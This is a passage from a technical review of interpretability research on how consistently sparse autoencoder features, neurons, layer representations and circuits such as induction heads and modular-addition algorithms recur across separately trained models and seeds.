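$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big),$$

with $\theta = 0.7$, and the estimate is the share of the other dictionaries that contain a match:

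$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is at most about 0.05.

The estimates have two peaks. Many latents reappear in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group reappears in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They found that 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. The relative variance of a yes-or-no property, $R_X = (1-p)/p$, is 0.05 at the threshold for stability and 19 at the threshold for instability.

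Gerasimov and colleagues found a mean reappearance probability of about 0.75, which means that on average about 75% of the anchor's latents have a match in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's comparable figure is 42%, but the two figures come from different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries half as large and compared only decoder directions.

The design of the autoencoder has a large effect. The following results are all for GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents.

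| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

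ReLU dictionaries contain almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain their stability, because at nearly equal explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), the ReLU dictionary still has more stable latents than the TopK one, though it uses almost three times as many active latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, reconstructs as well as the best TopK dictionary in the table and has a third as many unstable latents.

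As Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%.

Stability can almost disappear if too many latents are active at a time. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m for each of three sparsity levels. The share of a dictionary's latents that had a match in both of the others was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, nearly four fifths of the latents were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

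### What unstable latents contribute

In GPT-2, an unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%. The two kinds also differ in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from texts that activate it. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. For example, one unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable latent responds to reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

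To measure how much the latents matter, the researchers masked some of them by setting them to zero, then rebuilt the activations from the rest. They tested stable and unstable latents separately, and masked four times as many unstable ones because those are less active. Masking the unstable latents reduced the explained variance only slightly, whereas masking the stable ones reduced it substantially. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2, masking stable latents also harmed its next-word predictions much more than masking unstable ones.

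The masking tests average over ordinary web text, so a latent that is active on one token in 500 contributes little to the result, even if it is decisive for that token. The tests therefore show that unstable latents matter little for typical predictions, but a safety check may concern rare behavior.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests, in vision models, whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to dictionaries trained with other seeds. Of 640 sampled latents, 50 passed the test in all four other dictionaries in one setting, 211 in another and 368 in a third. In most dictionaries, the latents that passed reconstructed more of the variance than random sets of the same size, which agrees with the results for GPT-2. Because the share that passed ranged from 8% to 57%, a rate measured on one layer of one model may not apply to another.

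### Similar scores from different latents

Dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents, much as networks can reach the same loss with different circuits. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), five dictionaries trained from different starting weights for a very small language model left between 14.25% and 14.67% of the variance unexplained.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses artificial data with known features. In one setting, twenty dictionaries with different seeds had almost identical training curves but recovered only 3.6% of the features on average. The figure is low partly because the matching rule was strict. Half of the features did have a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with some latent. The share of latents active at a time was also about ten times the share of features active in the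 data, so a better sparsity setting might have recovered more.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that dictionaries can perform similarly without sharing most of their latents, in this case when trained on different amounts of data. They compared dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A variant of the TopK design trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference and did about as well on a test of whether a single latent can identify a given concept. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, it shared only 29% of its latents with the reference. The shared fraction was 17% with 25 million tokens and 2% with 5 million.

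This experiment varies the amount of data but probably not the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. With different seeds, the agreement would presumably be even lower.

The starting weights can influence a dictionary for a long time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the overlap between two dictionaries as the share of latents whose nearest neighbor in the other dictionary has a cosine above 0.9. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights but a different data order start out identical, and their overlap falls to 30% during training. Between dictionaries with different starting weights, the overlap rises during training and reaches 20% after about 200 million activations.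 The gap between the two figures suggests that the dictionaries still had traces of their starting weights at that point. Any match rate therefore depends partly on how long the dictionaries trained.

### Why training finds different latents

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the autoencoder's non-convex loss function. With a convex function, every start leads to the same minimum value, but a non-convex function can have many local minima, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. In a TopK autoencoder, this can happen early because the reconstruction error sends a gradient only to the $k$ most active latents. A latent that starts slightly closer to a feature becomes active on it and moves closer still, while the other latents that could have learned the feature receive no such gradient.

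But although non-convexity allows different solutions, it does not determine how much they differ. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected more overlap.

A shortage of latents would explain part of the difference. Suppose a model has 10,000 common features and 100,000 rare ones. A dictionary with 11,000 latents includes all the common features and 1,000 rare ones, which depend on the seed. Two such dictionaries share about 91% of their latents. With 20,000 latents, each dictionary includes 10,000 rare features, but only about 1,000 of these also appear in the other dictionary. The overlap therefore falls to 55%. The distribution of reappearance probabilities then has two peaks, at 1 for common features and at 0.1 for rare ones.

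Paulo and Belrose concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow, because the percentage of shared latents falls. In this example the percentage also falls, but the number of shared latents rises from about 10,000 to 11,000. If the percentage falls mainly because the dictionaries have too few latents, it should rise again once they are large enough to hold the rare features too.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide indirect support for this picture in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They studied two models that turn texts into vectors, one of them Google's gemini-embedding-2, and compared dictionaries of different sizes and dictionaries trained on different collections of text. Features active on more inputs were more likely to have a match in the other dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, dictionaries trained on different collections shared between 26% and 59% of their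 directions.

How often a latent is active only weakly predicts whether it will recur across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents present in all nine dictionaries tended to be the most active, but many latents found in only one dictionary were active more often than some of those found in all nine. Lim and colleagues found that when a stable and an unstable latent are picked at random, the stable one is active more often in only 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

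Concepts with several dimensions are another possible cause. If a concept fills a plane or a larger subspace, two dictionaries can describe it with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial features in a plane and found signs of it in GPT-2. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary did almost as well in another. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents also accurately described the unstable latents in other dictionaries. Unstable latents thus lie in a similar region of the activation space each time, even though their individual directions do not repeat.

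This region is large, however. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions spreads, and found that it was 59% to 65% of the full dimension for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. GPT-2's activation space has 768 dimensions, so the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of them, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The region could still consist of many small subspaces, each with its own concept.

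A result by Lim and colleagues also fits poorly with this explanation. They measured how crowded each latent's surroundings are by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region should allow many choices of axes. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which indicates that the matches were genuine. Multidimensional concepts could still cause instability if a dictionary covers each one with only a few, widely spaced latents.

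The two explanations differ on whether a single dictionary can cover all features. If dictionaries choose among rare features, each one is incomplete, and every new seed adds features that the others lack. If they choose different axes for the same subspaces, a single dictionary may already cover everything and look incomplete only because the matching criterion compares directions. One could test this by trying to rebuild an unmatched latent from a few latents of the other dictionary, which would work if the latent is a mixture of existing axes but not if it is a missing rare feature.

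### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A dictionary cannot be unique without sparsity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that linear autoencoders that reach the minimum loss agree only on a subspace, and any invertible mixing of the units within it does equally well. With a sparse autoencoder, only reordering or rescaling the latents leaves it exactly equivalent, although some mixing of latents that are active together can leave it approximately equivalent.

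Mathematicians have known for two decades that sparse dictionaries can be unique under certain conditions. Peng and colleagues prove a broader version. They assume that the activation vector for an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the $M$ columns of $A$ are feature directions of length 1, and $z(x)$ is a list of nonnegative strengths, at most $K$ of which are not zero. The theorem has two conditions. Any $2K$ directions must be far from linearly dependent, in the sense that some fixed $\gamma > 0$ satisfies

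$$\lVert Av\rVert_2 \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert_2 \quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The data must also contain every combination of $K$ features, with enough variation in their strengths. Then any other dictionary of $M$ latents that meets the first condition and reproduces every activation with at most $K$ active latents is the same as $A$, apart from the order of the latents.

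The case $K = 2$ illustrates the idea of the proof. Texts about cats and tennis vary in two directions, so their activations fill part of a plane. Texts about cats and algebra fill part of another plane. Another dictionary can use only two latents at a time, and a finite number of lines or other planes cannot cover the first plane, so some pair of its latents must span exactly that plane. Likewise, some pair must span the second plane. The two planes meet only along the direction for cats, so the two pairs must have one latent in common, and it must point along this direction. Peng and colleagues also show that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ latents at once to reproduce all the activations.

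Concepts that span several dimensions can violate the first condition. Any three directions in one plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem does not apply to the artificial planar features that Gerasimov and colleagues failed to recover. The second condition fails if two features always occur together, because the data then contain no information about their separate directions.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ now be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary with $m$ latents and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature $i$ if

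$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The theorem still requires that $K$ is right and that any two features sometimes occur apart. A feature is thus sure to appear in the dictionary if it is common compared with all the features for which there is no room.

If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the number of guaranteed features grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ this is $\sqrt{m}$, so making the dictionary 64 times as large multiplies the number of guaranteed features by only eight. Dictionaries in simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the guarantee is probably too pessimistic.

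The principle predicts that features in a small dictionary will persist in larger ones. In the Gemini model, 72.6% of the directions in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many directions do not depend on dictionary size. It comes from embedding models, though, and Peng and colleagues suggest also testing the theory on the residual stream of language models.

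A theorem about near-optimal dictionaries also does not guarantee that training finds one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge to the same latents, but they explicitly assume that all the best solutions have the same latents and that training approaches one of them. When two real dictionaries disagree, either assumption could be false.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

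Gerasimov and colleagues used the reappearance probabilities to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the result on about two million tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. On standard tests, it scored slightly higher for automatic interpretation (0.850 versus 0.818) but lower on two tests of targeted interventions.

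During the brief training, some of the selected latents moved toward directions with a lower reappearance probability, so directions that do not repeat seem to help somewhat with reconstruction. The method also requires several complete dictionaries, although a modest number is enough for stable latents to dominate the result. Lim and colleagues identify stable latents from only one dictionary. Their classifier uses crowding, frequency and four other statistics, and it ranks a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time.

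Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, restrict what a dictionary can learn by tying each latent to typical points in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on text but could not get competitive reconstruction. They also changed the error measure to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes ConSDL, a method based on sparse coding. In one comparison on Pythia-160M with about 64 active latents, ConSDL scored 0.82 on a measure of agreement between seeds and explained 88% of the variance, while another method, iSAE, scored 0.46 and explained 91%.

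A biased method can also give consistent results, so greater agreement is not in itself an improvement. This objection applies less to pooling than to a built-in restriction, because pooling selects latents that unrestricted runs found independently.

### Untrained networks and the limits of the method

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it cannot reveal learned features. Heap and colleagues showed that latents from such networks can still receive plausible automatic explanations. In the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, many latents also had high explanation scores, but few were stable across seeds. The large stable group in the trained GPT-2 must depend on training, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence of this than an explanation score. This supports the recommendation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*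 that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error.

Finding the same latent across seeds does not show that the model uses its direction in computation, since the dictionaries could all be responding to the same regularity in the activations. Overlap also falls when dictionaries are too small, poorly trained or set to the wrong sparsity, even though the model is unchanged, so low overlap does not show that the model lacks a definite set of features.

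Experiments on a single model also give a baseline for comparing separately trained models. If two dictionaries for one model share only 42% of their latents, then finding that dictionaries for two separately trained models share 40% after suitable alignment would not be evidence that the models differ.

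## How far separately trained models share neurons, representations and circuits

Retraining a language model changes its weights, its activation space and possibly the method by which it does its task, all of which stay the same when only a dictionary is retrained. The neurons and activation spaces of two runs don't line up, so researchers first have to decide which parts of the two models correspond. They have compared single neurons, whole layers, the timing of training and complete circuits. The runs usually agree less when the parts being compared are smaller.

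### Neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts and showed them the same photographs. They paired neurons across networks by how strongly their responses correlated. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every network, and others had none. Sometimes a small group of neurons in one network spanned the same subspace as a group in another, although the individual neurons did not match.

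Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted the matches for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed in seed and correlated every neuron of one model with every neuron of the others. For neuron $i$ of the first model, they calculated the excess correlation

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

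Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of another model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the same quantity after a random rotation has mixed the neurons of model $m$. The rotated correlation is a baseline for how well neuron $i$ matches arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this threshold, depending on the model.

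Differences in neuron order cannot explain this low figure, because the maximum over $j$ covers every neuron in the layer. A rotation cannot explain it either. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the neurons, unlike reordering them, would change what the network computes. The runs evidently distribute computation across their neurons differently. They may still represent the same features, since a feature represented by one neuron in the first run could be spread over twenty in the second.

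The 1% to 5% of neurons that pass need not be present in every run, because the criterion averages excess correlation across models. A neuron with an excess correlation of 0.7 in three models and zero in the fourth averages 0.525, so it passes.

The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, and others to a position in the text or to a topic. In the later layers, some raise or lower the probability of a set of next words. The features that recur as single neurons therefore seem to be unrepresentative of what the models learn.

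### Representations of whole layers

Comparisons of whole layers ignore how a network divides information among its neurons, and they find more agreement than comparisons of individual neurons do. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (*Individual differences among deep neural network models*, 2020) trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer, they tabulated how differently a network responded to each pair of images, then correlated the tables of two networks. The tables agreed almost completely in the first layer and much less in later ones, although the networks classified images about equally well. The researchers therefore advised neuroscientists who use such networks as models of the brain to study several copies instead of one.

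Kornblith and colleagues used a more lenient test when they introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in a second network with different initial weights. In a small image classifier, this was nearly always the layer at the same depth. This is compatible with the result of the stricter test, because a layer can resemble its counterpart more than any other layer and still differ from it considerably.

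More recent evidence on CKA across seeds is indirect. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) computed the CKA between every pair of layers within a single language model of 254 million parameters, producing a table that shows which layers form blocks of similar activations. They trained each of several such models with three seeds on 10 billion tokens, and the tables correlated highly across seeds. But this method never compares layers from different runs, so two runs could have the same blocks and represent different things in them. Varying the seed may also have changed less of the model than usual. The models had already trained on artificial sequences such as logical derivations, and only the parts that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions received new random weights before the training on text. If the seed affected only this second stage, the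 three runs shared most of their starting weights.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak directly tested whether one network can use another's representations by stitching the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another. When the two networks had the same architecture and differed only in seed, the combined network lost very little accuracy. The loss was also small when one network was trained on labeled images and the other without labels. This is strong evidence that the early layers supply what the late layers need for the task. It leaves open whether the networks also share information that the late layers don't use, which could matter on other data, as it did for McCoy's models.

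Van der Wal and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, to test for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Across runs of models of the same size, the probes' scores followed similar curves over the language models' training. The scores started to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly stabilized by step 10,000. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

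Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their scores measure how much information a probe can find, but they trained a separate probe for each run, so two runs could get the same score while storing the information along unrelated directions. They also measured the angles between probes, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run. These angles fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training, which means that the directions stabilize within each run, but they could still differ between runs.

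Two runs with equal probe scores may still use the probed information differently. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could partly read the number of open brackets from the activations, but removing the direction that the probe used barely changed the networks' accuracy.

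### The Platonic representation debate

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models come to represent the world more similarly as they get larger and better, even when their architectures and training data differ, because they all learn from the same underlying reality. If this *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is true, one would expect repeated runs of a single recipe, which differ only in seed, to agree at least as well as models with different architectures and training data. Simon and colleagues count common representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

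Huh and colleagues measured similarity by nearest neighbors. For each of $n$ inputs, they found the $k$ inputs that the first model represents most similarly, did the same for the second model, and calculated the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbors of input $i$ in model $A$. One can apply this even to a vision model and a language model by giving the first a set of photographs and the second their captions. Better language models had a higher overlap with vision models, but the highest value was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

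Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) replied in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. For CKA, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that two layers with $d$ neurons each respond to $n$ inputs with independent random numbers. CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. On the diagonal of each table, every input meets itself and gives a value of about $d$. The other entries are random, with a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. The diagonals agree even though the layers are unrelated, which gives

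$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.09 if each has 100 neurons and 0.80 if each has 4,000. Greater depth also tends to raise the score if one reports the best score over all pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model to break any real correspondence, and recompute the score many times. They count only the excess over the shuffled scores as similarity. This correction removed most of the convergence that global measures such as CKA had shown. The agreement on nearest neighbors remained significant, although the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbors. For unrelated models, the neighbor overlap averages $k/(n-1)$ whatever their width, so the correction had less to remove from this measure.

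Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, and on little else. This agreement is substantial but limited to small neighborhoods, which two models can share while arranging them differently and using different directions and circuits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that larger models might also converge on similar mechanisms if the Platonic hypothesis is correct, but this would need separate evidence.

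### The timing of training

Runs that differ internally can still learn the same things at the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at every checkpoint of the fifty *PolyPythias* runs using statistics such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, turning each run into a sequence of states.

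Runs of the smaller models changed state at nearly the same steps. In models with 160 million parameters, the second change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 800 steps, and the third at step 61,000, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The timing varied far more in the largest models, which had 410 million parameters. Even excluding the two outliers whose loss had spiked, their second change came at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 24,100.

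The other runs went through the states in order, but the two outliers also entered one state too early, skipped the next and fell back to an earlier one. They started to deviate long before their test scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues still needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably that a run would fail. A regression on the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in the final scores of the 410-million-parameter runs. With ten runs and five states, this figure may mostly reflect how easy it is to separate two very bad runs from eight normal ones.

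Trott followed one simple component through nine runs at each of four sizes in the same collection. A 1-back head is an attention head that looks mainly at the token immediately before the current one. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

In every run, the highest score among the heads rose sharply around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all runs and model sizes explained 95% of the variance. Most of that variance comes from the difference between the start and end of training, so the curve could fit this well even if the runs differed noticeably at any given step. In larger models, the score rose earlier and peaked higher. The higher peak may be partly due to having more heads, since the maximum of 384 scores tends to exceed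 the maximum of 24.

The location of these heads varied more than their timing. Some of this variation is meaningless, because the heads within a layer have no natural order. But relabeling cannot move a head from the third layer to the fourth, since the fourth layer receives the output of the third.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared nine runs of the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. They looked for attention heads that help determine what an ambiguous word means, as when "marinated" indicates that "lamb" is food. In all nine runs, attention to the helpful word increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

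Rivière and Trott disabled heads to confirm that they matter, but did so only in the original run, so the evidence from the other nine is limited to attention patterns. They also say that all the runs used the same sequence of training texts, whereas van der Wal and colleagues say that a new seed also changes the make-up of the batches. Whether the heads are in layer 3 or layer 4 could therefore depend on the starting weights, the data order or both.

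### Four seeds of a two-layer model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four runs of a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and about three million parameters. All four developed an induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase. In this circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer passes information to an induction head in the second. A head that attends to the current token also seems to be involved. The heads that take these parts differ from run to run:

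| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Two of the four runs use two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two use one of each. Head numbers are arbitrary, but renumbering the heads would not remove this difference. In all four runs, the previous-token heads are in the layer before the induction heads.

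Wang and colleagues also compared the runs at a coarser level by using susceptibilities, a quantity borrowed from statistical physics. They perturb the trained weights slightly, many times, in ways that do not raise the overall loss $L$ much. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy}^{C} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $\phi_C$ is the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of head $C$ change. A negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the model in general also make this token less likely, so the head seems to support the prediction. A positive value means that it seems to oppose it.

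Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues used the program UMAP to map the tokens, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. The tokens form a long, thin body with different kinds in different regions, such as the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases. The maps for the four seeds look strikingly alike. Each also has a "fin" of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, which suggests that the models count spaces. However, the fin formed differently across seeds, with a cluster of these tokens separating from the body during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

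Wang and colleagues judged the similarity of the maps by eye and studied only the first seed closely. In that run, 95% of the variation in the lists lies along one axis, on which all the heads support a token together or oppose it together. This axis does not depend on which head does what, so agreement along it is weak evidence that heads have similar roles across runs. The second axis accounts for only 2.6% of the variation but is better evidence. It separates repeated phrases from other tokens and depends most on the heads of the induction circuit, and the same pattern appears in the other three runs.

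### How networks learn to add on a circle

Modular addition is the best-understood case of circuits that differ between seeds. Its sums wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo $p = 113$ and worked out its method from the weights.

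The network first places each number on a circle. It represents $a$ by the two values $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which tells how many times the wave repeats as $a$ runs from 0 to 113. It does the same for $b$. It then multiplies these waves to obtain the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)-\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b),$$

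$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)+\cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

At the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $k=1$ alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.9985. Adding a wave with $k=15$ puts the neighbors much further below the correct answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then those off by 7 or 8, which score 1.83 compared with 2 for the correct answer. The second wave increases the margin from 0.0015 to 0.17.

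The run that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Runs with other seeds used the same method with other frequencies. The frequencies vary because the task does not favor any of them. Multiplying every number by a fixed $m$ that is not a multiple of 113 preserves addition, since $m(a+b) = ma+mb$, but turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The random starting weights are drawn the same way for every number, so every frequency is equally likely when averaged over seeds and training sets.

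There are 56 different frequencies, because $k$ and $113-k$ give the same wave. If each run learned five of them at random, a particular frequency would appear in 5/56, or about 9%, of runs, and two runs would share 0.45 frequencies on average. A researcher who treated each frequency as a feature would find almost no overlap between networks that work in the same way. The frequencies are random because of a symmetry, as is the sign of the magnetization in a cooled magnet.

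But this symmetry doesn't explain all the differences between runs. Each relabeling multiplies all five frequencies by the same $m$, so relabeling can't turn every set of five into every other. The roughly 3.8 million possible sets fall into 68,211 classes, and relabeling only turns a set into another in the same class. Networks from different classes have different margins and closest competitors. The number of frequencies also varies from run to run.

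### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also combine the two numbers in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method with multiplication the clock. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_k a+\cos w_k b\\ \sin w_k a+\sin w_k b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos (w_k(a+b)/2)\\ \sin (w_k(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

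On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and their midpoint is toward 3 o'clock. 7 and 11 also add up to 6, but their midpoint is toward 9 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and each other sum has its own line through the center, like the cuts in a pizza. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

The factor $\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)$ makes the pizza algorithm weak on some pairs. The numbers 0 and 6 also add up to 6, but they are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is at the center, where all the lines meet. On such pairs, a pizza network gets hardly any signal from that frequency and has to rely on others. A clock network's output is equally strong whatever the difference between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell the two kinds of network apart.

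The method a network learned depended mainly on its design. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while networks whose attention was fixed to treat both numbers equally learned the pizza method. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could also change the method, and some networks used both at once.

### One family of circuits or one algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question to other operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks on the composition of groups, which are sets of operations that one can carry out one after another, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each operation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. On the account of Chughtai and colleagues, the networks learn such matrices and score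 an answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

which is highest if $c$ is the result of combining $a$ and $b$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the formula becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so each frequency is one representation.

A mathematical group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network trained to compute the group's operation learns some of them. Chughtai and colleagues found that all their networks used circuits from one family, but the representations a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied with the seed. Their evidence supports what they call weak universality, in which every run draws its circuits from the same family, but not strong universality, in which every run learns the same circuits.

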